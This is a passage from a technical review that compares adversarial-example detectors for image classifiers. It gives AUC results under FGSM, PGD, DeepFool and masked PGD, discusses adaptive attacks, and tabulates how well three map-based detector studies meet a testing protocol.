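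The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a masked form of PGD that changes one randomly placed square with no limit on strength. The table gives the AUC of five detectors for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. MSP uses only the classifier's highest probability, KNN uses distances to neighbouring activations, and RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector. SCALE, which rescales activations, was the newest of the 16 detectors.

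| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
| KNN | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| SCALE | 0.002 | 0.663 | 0.578 | 0.069 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 | 0.900 |
| RMDS | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.510 |

Under PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUC below 0.06, so they almost always rated the attacked images as more normal than the clean ones. This is probably because PGD makes the network very confident in the wrong label, and many of these detectors treat high confidence as a sign of a normal image. Reversing their scores would let them detect PGD but make them worse than chance against FGSM and DeepFool.

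The Mahalanobis detector separated PGD images almost perfectly but did no better than chance on DeepFool, so testing only on PGD would have missed this failure.

On CIFAR-10, MSP had the highest AUC of all 16 detectors against DeepFool, at 0.869, although it uses only the classifier's confidence. A map-based detector should beat this baseline before anyone credits the maps for its performance. MSP's AUC against PGD was only 0.436, so the comparison should include attacks that produce high confidence as well as attacks that stop near the decision boundary.

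Two of the five combinations of network and dataset have identical printed results for every detector, which suggests a copying error. The results for ResNet-50 and for CIFAR-10 do not have this problem.

Lorenz and colleagues also compared the Grad-CAM maps of clean and attacked images, using pixel-by-pixel distance and SSIM. DeepFool fooled the classifier every time but often left the maps very similar. This conflicts with their proposed definition of an adversarial example, which requires the two maps to differ. The definition excludes almost nothing if any numerical difference counts, but it excludes many successful attacks if the difference must be clear. A detector that relies on a visible shift in the map would probably miss many DeepFool images.

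They recommend testing a detector in four stages. The first uses strong attacks, as FGSM alone is not enough, and the second uses larger datasets and other networks. The third is to plan how to counter attacks on the defence, and the fourth is to test against adaptive attacks. In their own experiments they attacked only the classifier, so the results do not show how well the two Mahalanobis-type detectors would work against an attacker who knew about them.

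### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors that did well in ordinary tests have repeatedly failed against adaptive attacks. In an earlier study that Aldahdooh and colleagues cite, Carlini and his co-author broke all ten detectors they tested. An ordinary attack isn't designed to evade a detector, so its images may carry traces that an informed attacker would remove.

In the master's thesis *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (2025), Rojas trained small networks to imitate the features of a ResNet-18 on clean images, and used the imitation error as the detection score. He compared this detector with LID, the Mahalanobis detector and one based on a generative network. When the attacker knew everything about the classifier and the detector, only his detector remained robust on two of the four datasets, and all four detectors failed on the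 other two.

An adaptive evaluation has to target the particular detector, including its threshold. *Learning to Verify* also recommends checking that each attack stays within the permitted perturbation size and reporting how often it succeeds, because a weak attack can make a detector look robust. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) states the goal, size limit and detection threshold for each adaptive attack, and reports the accuracy of the classifier and detector as one system. This joint accuracy matters because an attack that evades the detector but no longer fools the classifier has failed.

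The evaluation should include attacks that do not depend on gradients. The entropy detector counts grey values and NoiseCAM counts clusters. Both counts can stay the same under a small change and then jump, so their gradients may be of little use to an attacker. If a gradient attack fails for this reason, another kind of attack may still succeed. The researcher should also check that attacks succeed more often as the permitted perturbation grows. If they don't, they are probably not working properly.

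Adaptive tests are especially important for maps, because an attacker can change them deliberately, as Chou and colleagues did with Grad-CAM.

### Map-based detectors in recent comparisons

The comparisons by Aldahdooh, Lorenz and Rojas do not include detectors based on class activation maps. Aldahdooh and colleagues used Grad-CAM only to illustrate attacks, and Lorenz and colleagues used it to measure them. Detectors from 2025 and 2026 mostly use other signals, such as inconsistencies between layers, features from sparse autoencoders, or the responses of vision-language models. However, Pan and colleagues tested NoiseCAM, a map-based detector, on traffic signs in 2026 and found that it performed close to chance. There is thus little evidence on how map-based detectors compare with current alternatives.

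The table below applies the protocol to the original studies of three map-based detectors, including the exploit feature-map of Almuflih and colleagues. Tan and colleagues don't report how many of their scaled perturbations still fooled VGG-16 at each strength, so the network may have classified some of the weakened images correctly.

| Test | Spatial entropy (Amirian) | NoiseCAM (Tan) | Exploit feature-map (Almuflih) |
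|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from separate clean data | Not described | Fixed number of clusters, source not described | No threshold given |
| Detection at a stated low false positive rate | Yes, at 1, 5 and 10% | No, rates shown only in a chart | No, error rate only |
| Successful attacks counted separately | Success rates given, but no separate detection rates | Not after scaling the perturbations | No |
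| Several attacks | Five | One, at five strengths | Four named, no separate results |
| Several networks | No, VGG19 only | No, VGG-16 only | VGG19 and ResNet-50 named |
| Matched random noise | No | Yes | None reported |
| Blur and compression | No | Blur tested on the classifier, not the detector | None reported |
| Images with several objects | No separate rate | No separate rate | Designed for them, no separate rate |
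| Misclassified clean images | No separate rate | No separate rate | None reported |
| Adaptive attack on the detector | No | No | None reported |
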